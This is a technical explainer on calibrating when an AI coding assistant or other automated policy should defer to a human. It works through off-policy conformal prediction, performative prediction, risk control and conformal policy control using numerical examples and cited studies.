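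The settings of this test explain the large ratios. The logged policy took each of its four less preferred actions 2.5% of the time. If moving down is one of these and the new policy does it at least 30% of the time, one step down has a ratio of at least 12, and two together have a ratio of at least 144.

The shift mattered less in a simulated car race, where they predicted only four steps. Unweighted coverage fell from 94.3% to 93.0%, while their method stayed between 94.8% and 95.5%. They acknowledge that larger shifts can make the ratios extremely large and the regions trivial. A deferral rule with the same problem would make an assistant always ask.

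Both logged policies also took random actions, 10% of the time for the particles and 20% for the cars, so the alternatives had some chance of appearing in the data. A deferral rule with a fixed threshold gives them no such chance, because in any given state it either always defers or never does.

### Two environments with the same log

Suppose the coding assistant's users took over in every state with a score above 0.8. The developers want to know what would happen if the assistant acted in those states too. In one possible environment, an automatic check would catch any mistake in the assistant's edits there and restore the file, so the edits would be harmless. In another, each of those edits would delete the only copy of a dataset. The two environments are otherwise identical, including how projects respond to the users' edits.

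The assistant never acted above 0.8, so the log doesn't depend on what its edits would have done there, and both environments produce any given log with the same probability. If a fifth of sessions reach a high-score state, the assistant under the new rule would destroy no data in the first environment and a dataset in 20% of sessions in the second. A method that uses only the log must give the same estimate for both, so it must be wrong by at least ten percentage points in one of them, however many sessions the developers have logged.

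The new rule acts in these states with probability 1 and the old one with probability 0, so the density ratio divides by zero and is undefined. If the developers weight the logged cases anyway, they can't detect the problem from the effective sample size, because it is calculated only from those cases. It could be large even if every dangerous case is missing from the log.

*Conformal Off-policy Prediction* (2022) rules out this situation by assuming positivity, which means that the logged policy gives every action a probability safely above zero in every context. It also assumes no unmeasured confounders, so the coding assistant's log must record anything that affected both the decision to take over and the result.

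The second assumption can fail even if the assistant sometimes acted in every recorded state. Suppose half of the files of some type are dangerous to edit, and users know which ones, but the log doesn't record this. The assistant's edits are wrong 40% of the time on dangerous files and 4% of the time on safe ones. Users take over from the assistant on 90% of the dangerous files and 10% of the safe ones. The assistant's logged edits then have an error rate of 7.6%, because most are to safe files. If it edited all the files itself, the rate would be 22%. The records for the two kinds of file look the same, so no weights based on them can correct the estimate.

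Developers can get the missing information only from outside the log. They could have an experienced reviewer judge what each rejected edit would have done, which works as long as the reviewer can foresee the consequences. They could also let the assistant act in a randomly chosen 5% of high-score states, then weight each of those cases by 20 to estimate what happens if it always acts. But in the second environment, doing this over 1,000 high-score states would lead to about 50 lost datasets.

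Replay is safer where it is possible. Zhang, Wan and colleagues (2026), in *Calibration Is Not Control*, returned an agent to a recorded point in an ALFWorld task and ran each available option from there: continuing, handing over to an expert, or quitting. They kept a replay only if every step up to that point matched the original. They then trained predictors that differed only in their target. One predicted whether the agent would fail if it continued, and another how much a handover would achieve. Regret, the average loss compared with the best option, was 0.51 with the first target and 0.09 with the second.

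The difference arises because help can prevent some likely failures but not others. Among states with a predicted failure risk above 70%, handing over was the best option in 46% and quitting in 48%. Recalibrating the failure score can't separate these cases, because it changes the scores without changing their order.

On 300 new ALFWorld tasks, a controller trained on replayed outcomes handed over to GPT-5.4 in 35% of episodes and succeeded in 45%. A rule based on predicted failure handed over in 48% and succeeded in 37%. Zhang and colleagues can't tell how much of the gain came from better handovers and how much from better decisions about when to quit. The improvement was small on two sets of reasoning questions, where the only help was the same model checking its answer again.

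Running both continuation and handover used about twice as many resources as running continuation alone. The method also requires an environment that developers can restore exactly. They could restore a copy of a coding project, but they couldn't return the user to the same state of mind to record a second reaction.

### Deferring now or one step later

Developers can also use a log to learn a model of the environment. They estimate how each action changes the state and combine these estimates to predict what a new rule would lead to, rather than multiplying ratios along whole sessions. *Learning-to-defer for sequential medical decision-making under uncertainty* (Joshi, Parbhoo and Doshi-Velez, 2022) uses this approach to decide when an automated treatment policy should hand over to a clinician. The log contains only the clinicians' treatments and results, and the automated policy stays fixed.

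At each step, their method compares handing over now with letting the automated policy act now and reconsidering at the next step. In both cases, it assumes that the deferral rule will continue to operate afterwards. The calculation has four parts:

1. Fit a range of plausible environments to the log, with separate transition probabilities for each time step because a patient's response to treatment may change.
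2. Sample several environments from this range.
3. Starting at the last step and working backwards, calculate the expected total reward in each sampled environment if the clinician acts now, less a cost c, and if the automated policy acts now.
4. Defer if the first value is higher in more than a share τ of the sampled environments.

A rule based only on the current error can hand over too late. Joshi and colleagues built a synthetic problem in which one bad state has a reward of −5 and every other state +1. The automated policy makes its mistakes in earlier states, where the reward is still good but the wrong action makes the bad state more likely. Their method hands over in those earlier states, while a version based only on the immediate reward hands over after the damage has occurred.

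They also tested the method on a diabetes simulator and on the records of 32,960 people with HIV. In one HIV case, the automated policy followed a first-line therapy and deferral meant switching to a second-line one. In the other, the two policies were first-line therapies for different subtypes of the virus. The table gives the expected total reward, with the share of decisions deferred in brackets. The rewards don't include the penalty for deferring. Only figures in the same column are comparable.

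| Rule | Synthetic | Diabetes | HIV, first case | HIV, second case |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Automated policy alone | −1.8 | 13.2 | 5.8 | 3.3 |
| Expert policy alone | 5.5 | 34.2 | 14.1 | 5.6 |
| Defer now or one step later | 8.0 (51%) | 36.9 (40%) | 14.8 (34%) | 8.8 (46%) |
| Same model, immediate reward only | 5.6 (100%) | 36.8 (41%) | 9.7 (53%) | 4.6 (34%) |
| Same comparison, environment assumed constant | 5.6 (100%) | 34.3 (100%) | 11.0 (63%) | 4.3 (32%) |

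The full method did at least as well as the expert alone while deferring 34% to 51% of decisions, although its lead in the first HIV case was within the reported error. Looking further ahead mattered little in the diabetes simulator, where a treatment's effects appear quickly, but it mattered a lot in the other three problems.

Nobody treated patients with the combined policy, so the HIV results are estimates from records and need the same caution as any other off-policy prediction. In the diabetes simulator, a learned policy stood in for the clinician. The table shows each method with its best settings, which developers with only a log might not find.

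The last row shows how much the method depends on its model. The environment changed over time in all four problems. When Joshi and colleagues fitted a model that ignored this, the rewards fell, and in two problems the rule deferred every decision. Ignoring uncertainty about the model, by using one sampled environment instead of many, lowered the reward from 14.8 to 9.3 in the first HIV case and from 8.8 to 6.5 in the second, but hardly changed it in the other two problems.

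A coding assistant would be much harder to model than these patients. The diabetes simulator had 13 states and 25 actions, so the log could show what usually followed each combination. The assistant's state is a long text that rarely occurs twice, and a model of it would have to predict how both the project and the user respond. The model would also be least accurate in states that are rare in the log, and a new policy may visit those states more often.

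A model doesn't solve the problem of the two environments either. If the assistant never acted in a high-score state, the fitted transition probabilities for acting there come entirely from the developers' initial assumptions. Some sampled environments will be harmless and others disastrous, in proportions set by those assumptions alone. Setting τ low makes the assistant defer whenever a disaster is reasonably likely under them. This protects the dataset, but the user continues to make every decision in the high-score states, so the next log will again contain no examples of the assistant acting there.

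## What happens when changing the threshold changes the data again?

A log can't show what an untried rule would do in states where the old rule always deferred, but deploying the rule produces new data. Developers could therefore run the assistant, refit the threshold to the results, and repeat, but each new threshold changes the data again.

In the first version of the two-state example, the deployed rule accepted 95% of on-track proposals and 90% of off-track ones, and its selective risk was 9.3%. Suppose the developers now consider a stricter rule that accepts 90% of on-track proposals and 50% of off-track ones. Accepted proposals are still wrong 2% of the time on track and 50% of the time off track. The developers' data come from the first rule, under which 16% of steps were off track. On those states, the stricter rule would have a selective risk of

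(0.84 × 0.90 × 0.02 + 0.16 × 0.50 × 0.50) / (0.84 × 0.90 + 0.16 × 0.50) = 6.6%.

Developers with a 3% target would reject the stricter rule, even though it would meet that target in its own closed loop. Under this rule, the agent asks for help in half of off-track states, so a spell off track would last two steps on average instead of ten. The off-track share would then be 0.018/(0.018 + 0.50), or 3.5%, and the selective risk would be 2.9%.

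### A refit that never settles

Suppose they have three rules and choose the one that leads to the fewest questions while meeting the 3% target on the latest data. Two are the loose and middle rules above, and the third is a strict rule that accepts 70% of on-track proposals and 5% of off-track ones. The table gives the selective risk of all three rules on the states that each one produces when deployed.

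| Rule being judged | Data from loose rule | Data from middle rule | Data from strict rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| Loose (95% and 90% accepted) | 9.3% | 3.6% | 2.7% |
| Middle (90% and 50%) | 6.6% | 2.9% | 2.4% |
| Strict (70% and 5%) | 2.6% | 2.1% | 2.1% |

On data from the loose rule, only the strict rule passes, so the developers deploy it. The off-track share falls to 1.5%. On the new data, all three rules pass, and the developers bring back the loose rule because it leads to the fewest questions. The off-track share returns to 16% and the cycle restarts. If the strict and loose rules each run for half of all steps, the selective risk is 6.2% and the deferral rate is 18%. The middle rule would have given 2.9% and 11%. The developers would have kept it if they had started there, because the loose rule fails on data from the middle rule.

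The table also assumes that developers know whether deferred proposals were wrong. Under the strict rule, they see the results of only 70% of on-track proposals, yet they need to judge a rule that accepts 95%. They would need a reviewer to label the deferred proposals. *Performative Prediction with Selective Labels* (2026) studies this combination of missing outcomes and data that change in response to the model.

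### Stable rules and optimal rules

In 2020, Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues gave the name performative prediction to problems in which deploying a model changes the data it predicts. Brown, Hod and Kalemaj (2020), in *Performative Prediction in a Stateful World*, give the example of loan applicants who change how they use their credit cards to look more creditworthy. Let J(φ, θ) be the average loss of rule θ on the data that rule φ produces. Each cell of the table is a J of this kind, with selective risk as the loss. A rule θ* is performatively stable if no other rule does better on its data, so that

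J(θ*, θ*) ≤ J(θ*, θ) for every θ.

A rule is performatively optimal if it has the lowest J(θ, θ), where each rule is judged on the data it produces. With a 3% target, the optimal rule is the one that asks the fewest questions while still meeting the target. The middle rule is then both stable and optimal among the three.

A stable rule can also be a poor one. Suppose the user rewrites the file whenever the assistant asks, which leaves the assistant in an unfamiliar state for one step. A cautious rule defers on half of all steps, so half the states are unfamiliar. Its accepted proposals are wrong 1% of the time in familiar states and 4% in unfamiliar ones, or 2.5% overall. A looser rule defers on only 5% of steps, with error rates of 2% and 10%. On the cautious rule's data, the looser rule would have a selective risk of 6%, so the developers keep the cautious one. If they deployed the looser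 rule, unfamiliar states would become rarer, its selective risk would be 2.4%, and the assistant would ask a tenth as many questions. Both rules are stable, so refitting would never take the developers from one to the other. *Outside the Echo Chamber* (2021) gives more extreme cases, in which the stable points have the highest performative risk of all.

### When refitting converges

The standard convergence result, which *Dissecting Performative Prediction* (2026) restates, has three assumptions:

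- **Sensitivity.** Changing the rule's parameters by one unit moves the data by at most ε. The measure of movement is the Wasserstein distance, the smallest average distance one would have to move the cases to turn one distribution into the other.
- **Strong convexity.** The loss curves upwards around its minimum with a curvature of at least γ, so the best rule is well defined.
- **Smoothness.** The slope of the loss changes by at most β for each unit of change in the data or the parameters.

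When the data shift, the refitted rule changes by at most β/γ times the size of the shift. That change then shifts the data again, by at most ε times the size of the change. Each change in the rule is therefore at most εβ/γ times the previous one, so refitting converges to a single stable rule if ε < γ/β. If εβ/γ = 0.5, ten rounds reduce the distance to the stable rule by a factor of at least 1,000.

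A version of the coding example has a similar multiplier. Let the developers set the off-track acceptance rate b to any value while on-track acceptance stays fixed. If they always pick the largest b that meets a target r on the latest data, then

new b = k × (1 − old b), where k = (r − 0.02) / (0.02 × (0.50 − r)).

With a 3% target, k is 1.06, so every refit overshoots by slightly more than the last. Starting from 90%, the developers would choose 11%, 95%, 5% and then 100%, at which point the assistant never asks when it is off track. With a 2.5% target, k is 0.53 and the choices settle at about 34%. But they pass through 50% on the way, where the actual selective risk is 2.9%, so intermediate rules can exceed the target even when the choices converge.

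The theorem applies only if all three assumptions hold. It doesn't cover a choice among three separate rules, because such a choice has no curvature. *Performative Prediction with Neural Networks* (2023) shows that refitting can converge without a convex loss under a different assumption about how the data respond. *The Stability of Online Algorithms in Performative Prediction* (2026) notes that most earlier results still require small changes in a model to produce small changes in the data.

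### When the effects build up

The basic theory assumes that the data depend only on the current rule. In the two-state example, though, the off-track share also depends on where the assistant was at the previous step. Brown and colleagues therefore let the next distribution depend on both the current distribution and the deployed rule. The two-state example is an instance of one of their special cases, a Markov chain whose transition probabilities are set by the rule.

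Refitting now converges if ε(1 + β/γ) < 1, where ε limits the response to both the rule and the previous distribution. If β = γ, ε must be below one half, compared with one in the basic theory. They show that the stricter condition is necessary using an example in which the outcome is a single number d. The next outcome is 1 + εd + εθ, where θ is the prediction. The best prediction is the last outcome, so each round multiplies the change in θ by 2ε. At ε = 0.6, successive predictions move further apart each round. Without the εd term, they would settle at 2.5.

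Brown and colleagues prove that waiting for the data to settle before each refit converges under similar conditions, but it still diverges in their counterexample. With ε = 0.6 and θ held fixed, the outcome settles at 2.5 + 1.5θ, so each refit moves θ 1.5 times as far as the last. They also simulated loan applicants in three groups, two of which reacted to out-of-date rules. Waiting for every group to catch up took fewer refits when the response was weak or moderate, but more time overall at every strength they tried.

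How long the developers wait before measuring does matter. After they switch from the loose rule to the middle one, the gap between the current off-track share and its long-run value roughly halves at each step. After a switch from the strict rule to the loose one, the gap shrinks by only 12% per step. A short trial therefore captures most of the benefit of a tighter rule but misses much of the harm from a looser one.

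Brown and colleagues define the optimal rule by its long-run loss, after the data have settled. They prove that stable and optimal rules are close when ε is small, but admit that an institution has no clear way to verify that a fixed response exists, let alone measure its sensitivity.

### Loosening from the safe end

Li, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Performative Risk Control*, avoid the cycle by moving in one direction only. Let λ be a level of caution, where λ = 1 means that the assistant asks about everything and has no loss. The developers choose a maximum average loss α and proceed as follows:

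1. They deploy λ = 1.
2. They collect n independent cases under the current λ.
3. For each lower λ, they add its average loss on those cases, a confidence width c for sampling error, and a guard of τ times the distance from the current λ.
4. They deploy the lowest λ for which this sum is at most α.
5. They repeat steps 2 to 4 until a round lowers λ by less than a preset minimum, and keep the last value.

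The guard covers the change in the data that the new λ will cause. Li and colleagues assume that moving λ by some distance shifts the distribution of losses by at most γ times that distance (γ here is a sensitivity, not a curvature). If τ is at least γ and the confidence bound holds, then

loss after the move ≤ average loss on old data + c + γ × step ≤ α − τ × step + γ × step ≤ α.

Suppose α is 5%, c is 1% and τ is 0.2. Lowering λ from 1 to 0.85 adds a guard of 3 points, so the developers can make this change only if the average loss at 0.85 is at most 1% on the old data. Smaller steps need a smaller guard, so the developers can approach the limit gradually.

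With probability 1 − δ, every deployed λ keeps the loss within α, and the last one comes within a chosen margin Δα of that limit. The minimum step is (Δα − 2c)/(2τ), so a larger guard means smaller steps and more rounds. If the sample is too small for the chosen margin, the procedure stays at λ = 1.

Like conformal risk control, the method requires a loss that never rises as λ rises, so it can bound the executed-error rate but not selective risk. The loose rule would have an executed-error rate of 2.5% on data from the strict rule, compared with 8.8% in its own loop. A guard of at least 6.3 points would therefore cover the increase that restarted the cycle.

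Their experiments simulate a deferral rule for credit applications. A model predicts the risk that an applicant will fall seriously behind on payments. The lender approves low-risk applications automatically and sends the rest to a person. Applicants whose predicted risk is within 0.3 of the cut-off lower that prediction by 0.3 to get approved. The loss counts automatic approvals of applicants who later fall behind. With a limit of 30%, a margin of 8.2 points and 2,000 cases per round, the loss stayed within the limit as the lender loosened the rule.

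Li and colleagues calculated that γ was at most 1.38, but setting τ to 0.5 also controlled the final loss. At τ = 1 and τ = 2, the final loss almost never fell outside its intended range, although the guarantee allowed this in 10% of runs. The method was therefore more cautious than necessary here. Li and colleagues could bound γ because they had defined how the applicants responded, but a lender with real applicants would have to estimate γ.

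A second experiment limited the average of the worst 10% of losses, which matters more when a few errors cause most of the harm. This average can magnify a shift tenfold, so τ had to be at least ten times γ, and the experiment used 10,000 cases per round.

### Calibrating at the equilibrium

Mahrous and Di Pietro (2026), in *Conformal Prediction at Performative Equilibrium*, require less protection during refitting and want prediction sets that reach their stated coverage once refitting has led to a stable predictor. An assistant could use such sets by acting only when the set for its proposal contains "right" and not "wrong". Sets that always contain both labels have perfect coverage, but they would make the assistant ask about every proposal.

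They assume that the total variation distance between the data from two predictors is at most L times the distance between the predictors. They prove that if L is 1 or more, no procedure can guarantee both coverage at the stable point and informative sets in every environment that meets the assumption.

The proof uses two environments in which a model predicts the probability of an event. The event happens slightly more often than predicted in the first environment and slightly less often in the second. After a prediction of 50%, for example, it might happen 50.1% of the time in the first and 49.9% in the second. Each refit moves the prediction to the observed frequency, which shifts the frequency again. The first environment ends at 99.9% and the second at 0.1%. With too few cases to detect a difference of 0.2 percentage points, the developers can't know which label to exclude.

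If L is below 1, the same amplification is finite. Suppose the event has probability a + Lθ when the prediction is θ. The stable prediction is a/(1 − L), so an error of δ in estimating a becomes δ/(1 − L) at the stable point. With L = 0.5, an error of two points becomes four, and with L = 0.9 it becomes 20. Halving a sampling error takes four times as much data, so the sample must grow in proportion to

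1/(1 − L)².

Mahrous and Di Pietro call this factor the price of performativity. It is 4 at L = 0.5 and 100 at L = 0.9.

Their method has three stages:

1. Deploy a predictor, collect data and refit, repeating until the predictor is close to stable.
2. For predictors with continuous parameters, discard the early versions and average the later ones to reduce sampling noise.
3. Deploy the result, collect a fresh sample and set the threshold by ordinary split conformal calibration.

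If the final predictor is within a distance e of the stable one, coverage at the stable point is at least 1 − α − Le. As in Mittal and Gupta's bound, coverage falls by at most the total variation distance, and here that distance is at most Le. The average in stage 2 matches the best possible dependence on sample size only if the loss function is smooth and strongly convex. For a finite set of predictors, the proven result is weaker, and the data requirement grows with 1/(1 − L)³.

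In simulations with L between 0 and 0.7, the sample needed to bring the coverage shortfall below two points was roughly 107/(1 − L)² + 97. At L = 0.7 this is about six times the sample needed without feedback. The theoretical factor of 11 applies only to the first term, since the 97 doesn't depend on L. In a credit-scoring simulation with a 90% coverage target, the coverage of intervals calibrated on old data fell well below the target as applicants' responses grew stronger. The new method stayed close to the target by using wider intervals.

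The guarantee doesn't cover the rules the developers deploy while they are still refitting. That may be acceptable for a forecast, but an assistant can delete files during the refitting rounds. Li and colleagues' method suits an assistant better because its guarantee covers every round.

### When one action changes the whole session

A single destructive edit doesn't violate these assumptions, because they concern averages over many sessions. If scores are spread out, a slightly looser threshold changes few decisions. But long sessions make the condition much harder to meet.

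Suppose the assistant's scores are spread evenly between 0 and 1 at every step, regardless of what came before. Moving the threshold by x then changes the decision at a given step with probability x. As in Ross and Bagnell's argument, the probability that at least one decision changes in a session of T steps is at most Tx. If a changed decision alters the session's loss by h on average, Li and colleagues' γ can be as high as Th. With 50 steps and h = 0.1, γ can be as high as 5.

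Their method would still work with such a γ, but slowly. With a loss limit of 10%, a margin of 8 points and a confidence width of 2 points, the first step could lower λ by at most 0.016. The minimum step would be 0.004, so the procedure could take up to 250 rounds, each needing roughly 2,800 complete sessions. If the score is the model's stated confidence in round numbers, even a large γ may not be enough, since moving the threshold past 80% could change many decisions at once.

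Total variation is even stricter because it counts any difference between histories, including harmless ones, so L could be close to 50 for an agent whose state is its whole history. L also depends on the threshold's units. Expressing the threshold in percentage points instead of fractions divides L by 100 without changing the assistant. The limit of 1 therefore has a clear meaning only on a scale like the proof's, where refitting copies an observed frequency.

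Mahrous and Di Pietro suggest estimating L from pilot deployments. In the two-state example, that could badly mislead the developers. If on-track acceptance stays at 95%, the slope of the off-track share with respect to the off-track acceptance rate b is 0.02 at b = 5%, 0.07 at 50%, 1.3 at 90% and 53 at 100%. Developers who ran pilots with cautious rules would measure a weak response and miss the steep rise that begins where the assistant stops getting help with its mistakes.

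If L is too high, they recommend weakening the feedback instead of collecting more data. The coding assistant's developers could also send the user a random tenth of the proposals that the rule accepts. The assistant would then have at least a 10% chance per step of recovering at any threshold, and the steepest slope would fall from 53 to about 1.1. This works only if the user can repair the damage. Developers can also limit how far each update moves the policy, so the new data stay close to the calibration data.

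## How far can a policy change before its old calibration fails?

Developers who want to limit an update need to know how large a change their old data can support. The methods in the last section relied on a sensitivity constant, which someone has to estimate by deploying rules and watching the results. Developers can often calculate one part of the change directly, by comparing how likely the old and new policies are to choose a given action. *Conformal Policy Control* (Prinster, Fannjiang and colleagues, 2026) uses this comparison, along with data from a policy whose risk is acceptable, to work out how far an untested policy may depart from that policy.

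### When the log helps to choose the policy

Weighted conformal calibration assumes that developers chose the new policy without looking at the calibration cases. In practice, they may train the next version on the log, or use the log to estimate the risk of several versions and deploy the boldest one that seems safe. Choosing a version this way favours those whose risk the log happens to understate, so the estimate for the chosen version will tend to be too low even if every estimate is right on average.

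A feedback covariate shift is a covariate shift in which the new inputs depend on the earlier data. Fannjiang and colleagues formalised it in 2022 for designing biological molecules, where scientists train a model on molecules they have measured and use it to choose the next ones. *Conformal Validity Guarantees Exist for Any Data Distribution* extended the theory to many rounds in 2024.

The correction uses every order in which the logged cases and the new one could have arrived. A case's weight is the total probability of the orders in which it comes last, divided by the total probability of all the orders. Suppose the first version of the coding assistant keeps an unused function with probability 80% and deletes it with probability 20%. The log has one case, in which the assistant kept the function. The developers train on that case and get a second version that deletes with probability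 60%, and the new case is a deletion. The order in which the assistant first keeps and then deletes has probability 0.8 × 0.6 = 0.48.

In the other order, the deletion comes first and the developers train on it instead. Suppose this training would have produced a version that keeps functions with probability 70%. This order then has probability 0.2 × 0.7 = 0.14, and the logged case gets a weight of 0.14/0.62, or 23%. Ordinary density ratios treat the second version as fixed and would give the logged case only 14%.

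Nobody can calculate these weights exactly for a log of realistic size, because even twenty cases have 2.4 quintillion possible orders, and each could require its own training run. Prinster and colleagues also point out that the earlier methods give valid prediction sets for a policy someone has already chosen. If developers use those sets to choose the policy, they create a dependence that the weights don't account for. *Conformal Policy Control* therefore calibrates the choice of policy itself.

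### A cap on the likelihood ratio

The likelihood ratio of an action is its probability under the new policy divided by its probability under the old one. The method caps this ratio at β and rescales the probabilities so that they sum to 1:

mixed policy(action | state) ∝ min(π_new(action | state), β × π_old(action | state)).

A small enough β gives back the old policy, and a large enough one gives the new policy. Developers then proceed as follows:

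1. They run the old policy, whose true risk must be at most the tolerance α, and record the loss from each action on a scale from 0 to 1.
2. They train a new policy by any method, keeping some of the data aside for calibration.
3. They choose a grid of caps and start with the smallest.
4. They weight each calibration case by how much more likely its action is under the mixed policy than under the policies that produced the log. They then calculate the weighted average loss, including one imaginary case with the largest possible weight and a loss of 1.
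5. If this average is at most α, they move to the next larger cap. They stop at the first cap that fails and keep the last one that passed.

Suppose the old version of the assistant leaves an unused function alone 80% of the time, comments it out 18% of the time and deletes it 2% of the time. For the new version, these figures are 30%, 30% and 40%. In 1,000 logged cases, the old version was wrong about 8 of the 800 functions it left alone, 9 of the 180 it commented out and 10 of the 20 it deleted.

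| Cap β | Leaves alone | Comments out | Deletes | Weighted risk | With the imaginary case |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.375 | 80% | 18% | 2% | 2.7% | 2.8% |
| 2 | 47% | 47% | 6% | 5.9% | 6.2% |
| 5 | 43% | 43% | 14% | 9.7% | 10.4% |
| 20 | 30% | 30% | 40% | 21.8% | 23.3% |

With a 10% tolerance, the developers choose a cap of 2. A cap of 5 fails only because of the imaginary case. At a cap of 2, the assistant deletes functions about three times as often as before, rather than twice, because capping deletions leaves some probability unassigned, and rescaling spreads it over all three actions.

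The developers can use the mixed policy without training a third model. The assistant uses rejection sampling, drawing an action from the new version, accepting it with probability min(1, β × π_old/π_new), and drawing again if it is rejected. At a cap of 2, the assistant always accepts leaving a function alone or commenting it out, but accepts a deletion only 10% of the time. It accepts 64% of draws overall, so each action takes about 1.6 draws on average. With a small cap, drawing from the old version is more efficient.

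An action that the old policy never takes has probability zero under any cap, so the method leaves the decision to users in states where they had always taken over.

### Why the search starts from the safe end

Conformal risk control assumes that more caution never increases the loss, so it can start with the riskiest setting and stop at the first one that passes. Under that assumption, a search from the safest setting would end at the same place. But a smaller cap doesn't always lower the risk. In the table, the share of functions that the assistant comments out rises from 18% to 47% and then falls to 30%. If commenting out were the dangerous action, the risk would rise and fall too.

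The search from the safe end accepts a cap only if every smaller cap also passes. A search from the risky end would start with the largest caps, where a few heavily weighted cases can decide the estimate, and would accept the first cap whose estimate happened to be low. In a synthetic test by Prinster and colleagues, standard conformal risk control exceeded its limits on non-monotone losses, while the version that searches from the safe end stayed within them. However, this version can miss a good policy at a larger cap if smaller caps fail.

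The direction of search doesn't guarantee the tolerance by itself. The theorem bounds the expected risk by

α + max(α, 1 − α) × ε,

where ε is the average relative change in the chosen cap when a different case replaces one of the calibration cases. If α is 10% and ε is 2%, the bound is 11.8%. The proof also needs the policy to change smoothly with the cap, which the capping formula ensures. Developers therefore don't have to assume that the loss itself changes smoothly. But the theorem uses the exact weights over all orders, whereas the experiments approximated them by treating all past policies as a single mixture.

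### Three experiments

The first experiment tested the search without any policy update. GPT-3.5-Turbo had answered medical questions, and GPT-4o had split the answers into separate claims. The task was to set a confidence threshold that limited the share of false claims among those kept. Like selective risk, this share can rise or fall as the threshold becomes stricter. Over 25 random splits of the data, the safe-first search met every target and kept at least as many true claims as Learn-Then-Test, often many more.

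In the second, a model selected which data to learn from. It started with records from a safe region and then prioritized the records it was most uncertain about, but many of these violated an artificial constraint. The three datasets covered a simulated robot arm, noise from aircraft wings and healthcare use. The method kept violations at the 20% limit while prediction error fell. In some cases, the final error was lower than without the limit.

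The third came closest to a language-model agent. Prinster and colleagues had a model with 14 million parameters propose sequences of 32 tokens in a synthetic version of molecule design, and after each round they trained it on the scores of its own proposals. Without a cap, more than 80% of its proposals soon broke the design rules. The caps controlled this share, and some tolerances above 60% led to slightly better designs than no cap, probably because the model wasted fewer attempts. A 60% failure rate may be acceptable when a failure only means running one more simulated test, but it would be too high for an assistant that deletes files.

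### From average risk to this policy's risk

The guarantee in *Conformal Policy Control* is marginal, so an unlucky log can still lead to a policy whose risk is above the tolerance α. In *High Probability Risk Control for Online Policy Learning*, Guo, Prinster and colleagues (2026) aim to limit the chance of this by requiring P(risk of the chosen policy > α) ≤ δ.

They first need better weights. They make a table with a row for each policy and a column for each case, and fill it with the probability that each policy gives to each action. They then rescale the rows and columns in turn until each sums to 1. The last row approximates each case's chance of coming last. This avoids listing every order, but it ignores how a different order would have changed the later policies. In the example with one logged case, it would give that case a weight of 29% instead of 23%.

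Next comes a safety margin that covers all the candidate policies together:

1. For each candidate, they calculate how much each case contributes to the estimation error.
2. They multiply the contributions by random numbers from a normal distribution, using the same numbers for every candidate, and add them up.
3. They record the largest total among the candidates.
4. They repeat this many times and take the value that a share 1 − δ of the recorded totals stays below.

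A candidate policy may run if its estimated risk plus this margin is at most α. If none qualifies, a known safe policy runs instead. Developers can pick whichever qualifying candidate performs best, because the margin covers the worst error among all candidates.

The guarantee holds in the limit as the number of rounds grows, so it doesn't give a firm bound after, say, ten rounds. It also applies to each round separately, so with δ = 10%, two rounds out of 20 could exceed the tolerance on average.

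| Task | Quantity limited | α | δ | Repetitions | Does the data change the policy? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Breast cancer diagnosis | missed cancers | 4% | 10% | 500 | yes |
| Stock investment | choosing the worst option | 10% | 10% | 500 | yes |
| SafetyBench questions | errors among answered questions | 10% | 20% | 200 | no |

The method had the lowest risk of those compared on all three tasks, and it met its probability target. The SafetyBench test of safety questions is the closest to a deferral rule, because the model may refuse to answer and the limit applies to selective risk. But Guo and colleagues fixed the sequence of model versions in advance, so the answers could not affect the next version, and answering one question did not change the next question.

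They also repeated the medical-claims test, this time with 1,000 splits. The search by Prinster and colleagues controlled the average share of false claims but exceeded the target in too many individual splits. Learn-Then-Test met the high-probability target but was much more cautious than the new method. The comparison supports using the margin, but this test again involved no shift.

### What the cap misses within a session

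Both methods correct for a change in the policy π but assume that d, the distribution of contexts in which the agent acts, stays fixed. Guo and colleagues also assume that the contexts are drawn independently. The data affect the next policy, but an action does not affect the next state.

That assumption fails for the coding assistant. In the two-state example, the assistant made the same proposals with the same probabilities before and after deployment, so the likelihood ratio of every proposal was 1. No cap above 1 would have changed anything, yet the off-track share rose from 2% to 16%.

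Treating a whole session as one action solves this in principle. The context is then the starting project and request, and the loss measures the session's result. The ratio for the session is the product of the ratios at every step, as in off-policy prediction. The theorem allows actions of any length, provided that sessions are independent and the distribution of starting projects stays the same.

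But the assistant can't carry out this mixed policy by rejection sampling on a real project, because it will have already made the edits by the time it knows the session's ratio. It could run the session on a copy and transfer the result only if the session passes. In the earlier example, where the old policy splits its choices 50/50 and the new one splits them 70/30, the assistant would accept only about 30% of 50-step sessions with a cap of 5, and the user would have to answer questions in the discarded ones too.

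The assistant could instead cap the ratio at every step and reject one action at a time, while the developers calibrate the step cap on whole logged sessions. The more general theorem by Prinster and colleagues allows this sort of control parameter, but the guarantee becomes weaker because small changes in each step's policy add up over the session. The imaginary case also adds more to the estimated risk as the step cap rises. If each step's ratio after rescaling can reach 1.05, an assistant that used to delete a function 2% of the time could do so at most 2.1% of the time. The ratio for 50 steps can then reach 11.5, and with 1,000 logged sessions the imaginary case adds about 1.1 percentage points to the estimated risk. If each step's ratio can reach 1.10, the ratio for 50 steps can reach 117, and the imaginary case alone adds 10.5 percentage points, which exceeds a 10% tolerance.

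Even a single edit can have this problem, because the probability a language model gives it is the product of its tokens' probabilities. If the ratio between the two models' probabilities is 1.1 on each of 200 tokens, the ratio for the whole edit is about 190 million. To compute these ratios, developers need the token probabilities of both models, which a company that sells access to a model may not provide. Prinster and colleagues tested sequences of 32 tokens, and neither paper tested a multi-step agent whose actions change its later states.

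### Carrying the old threshold over with a margin

Research on robot control uses another approach that covers later states directly. A robot's controller often relies on an imperfect model of how the robot moves, so engineers add a safety margin r to allow for the model's error. They can set r by running the robot, recording the largest error in each run and taking a high conformal quantile q of those errors. But changing the margin changes how the controller acts, which can change the errors.

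*Robust Conformal CBF and CLF Controllers via Iterative Policy Updates* (Mirzaeedodangeh, Shekhtman et al., 2026) gives an example in which calibration makes a safe system unsafe. The system is safe while its position x is at least zero. The controller's model has the direction of control wrong, so a command meant to raise x lowers it. During calibration, a constant command of −0.3 moves the system away from the boundary, and every run is safe. The calibrated margin, about 1.34 for a 90% target, makes the controller issue positive commands to stay further from the boundary, but these push the system across it. The share of safe runs falls from 100% to 0%, and the share whose model error stays within the margin falls from 90% to 0%.

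The remedy is to bound how much a policy update can raise the score. Cherenson and Panagou (2026), in *Distributed Interactive Conformal Prediction for Multi-Agent Systems*, state the argument compactly. Compare two runs with the same starting conditions and the same random events, one under each policy. If the new run's score is at most M above the old one's, then

old score ≤ q implies new score ≤ q + M.

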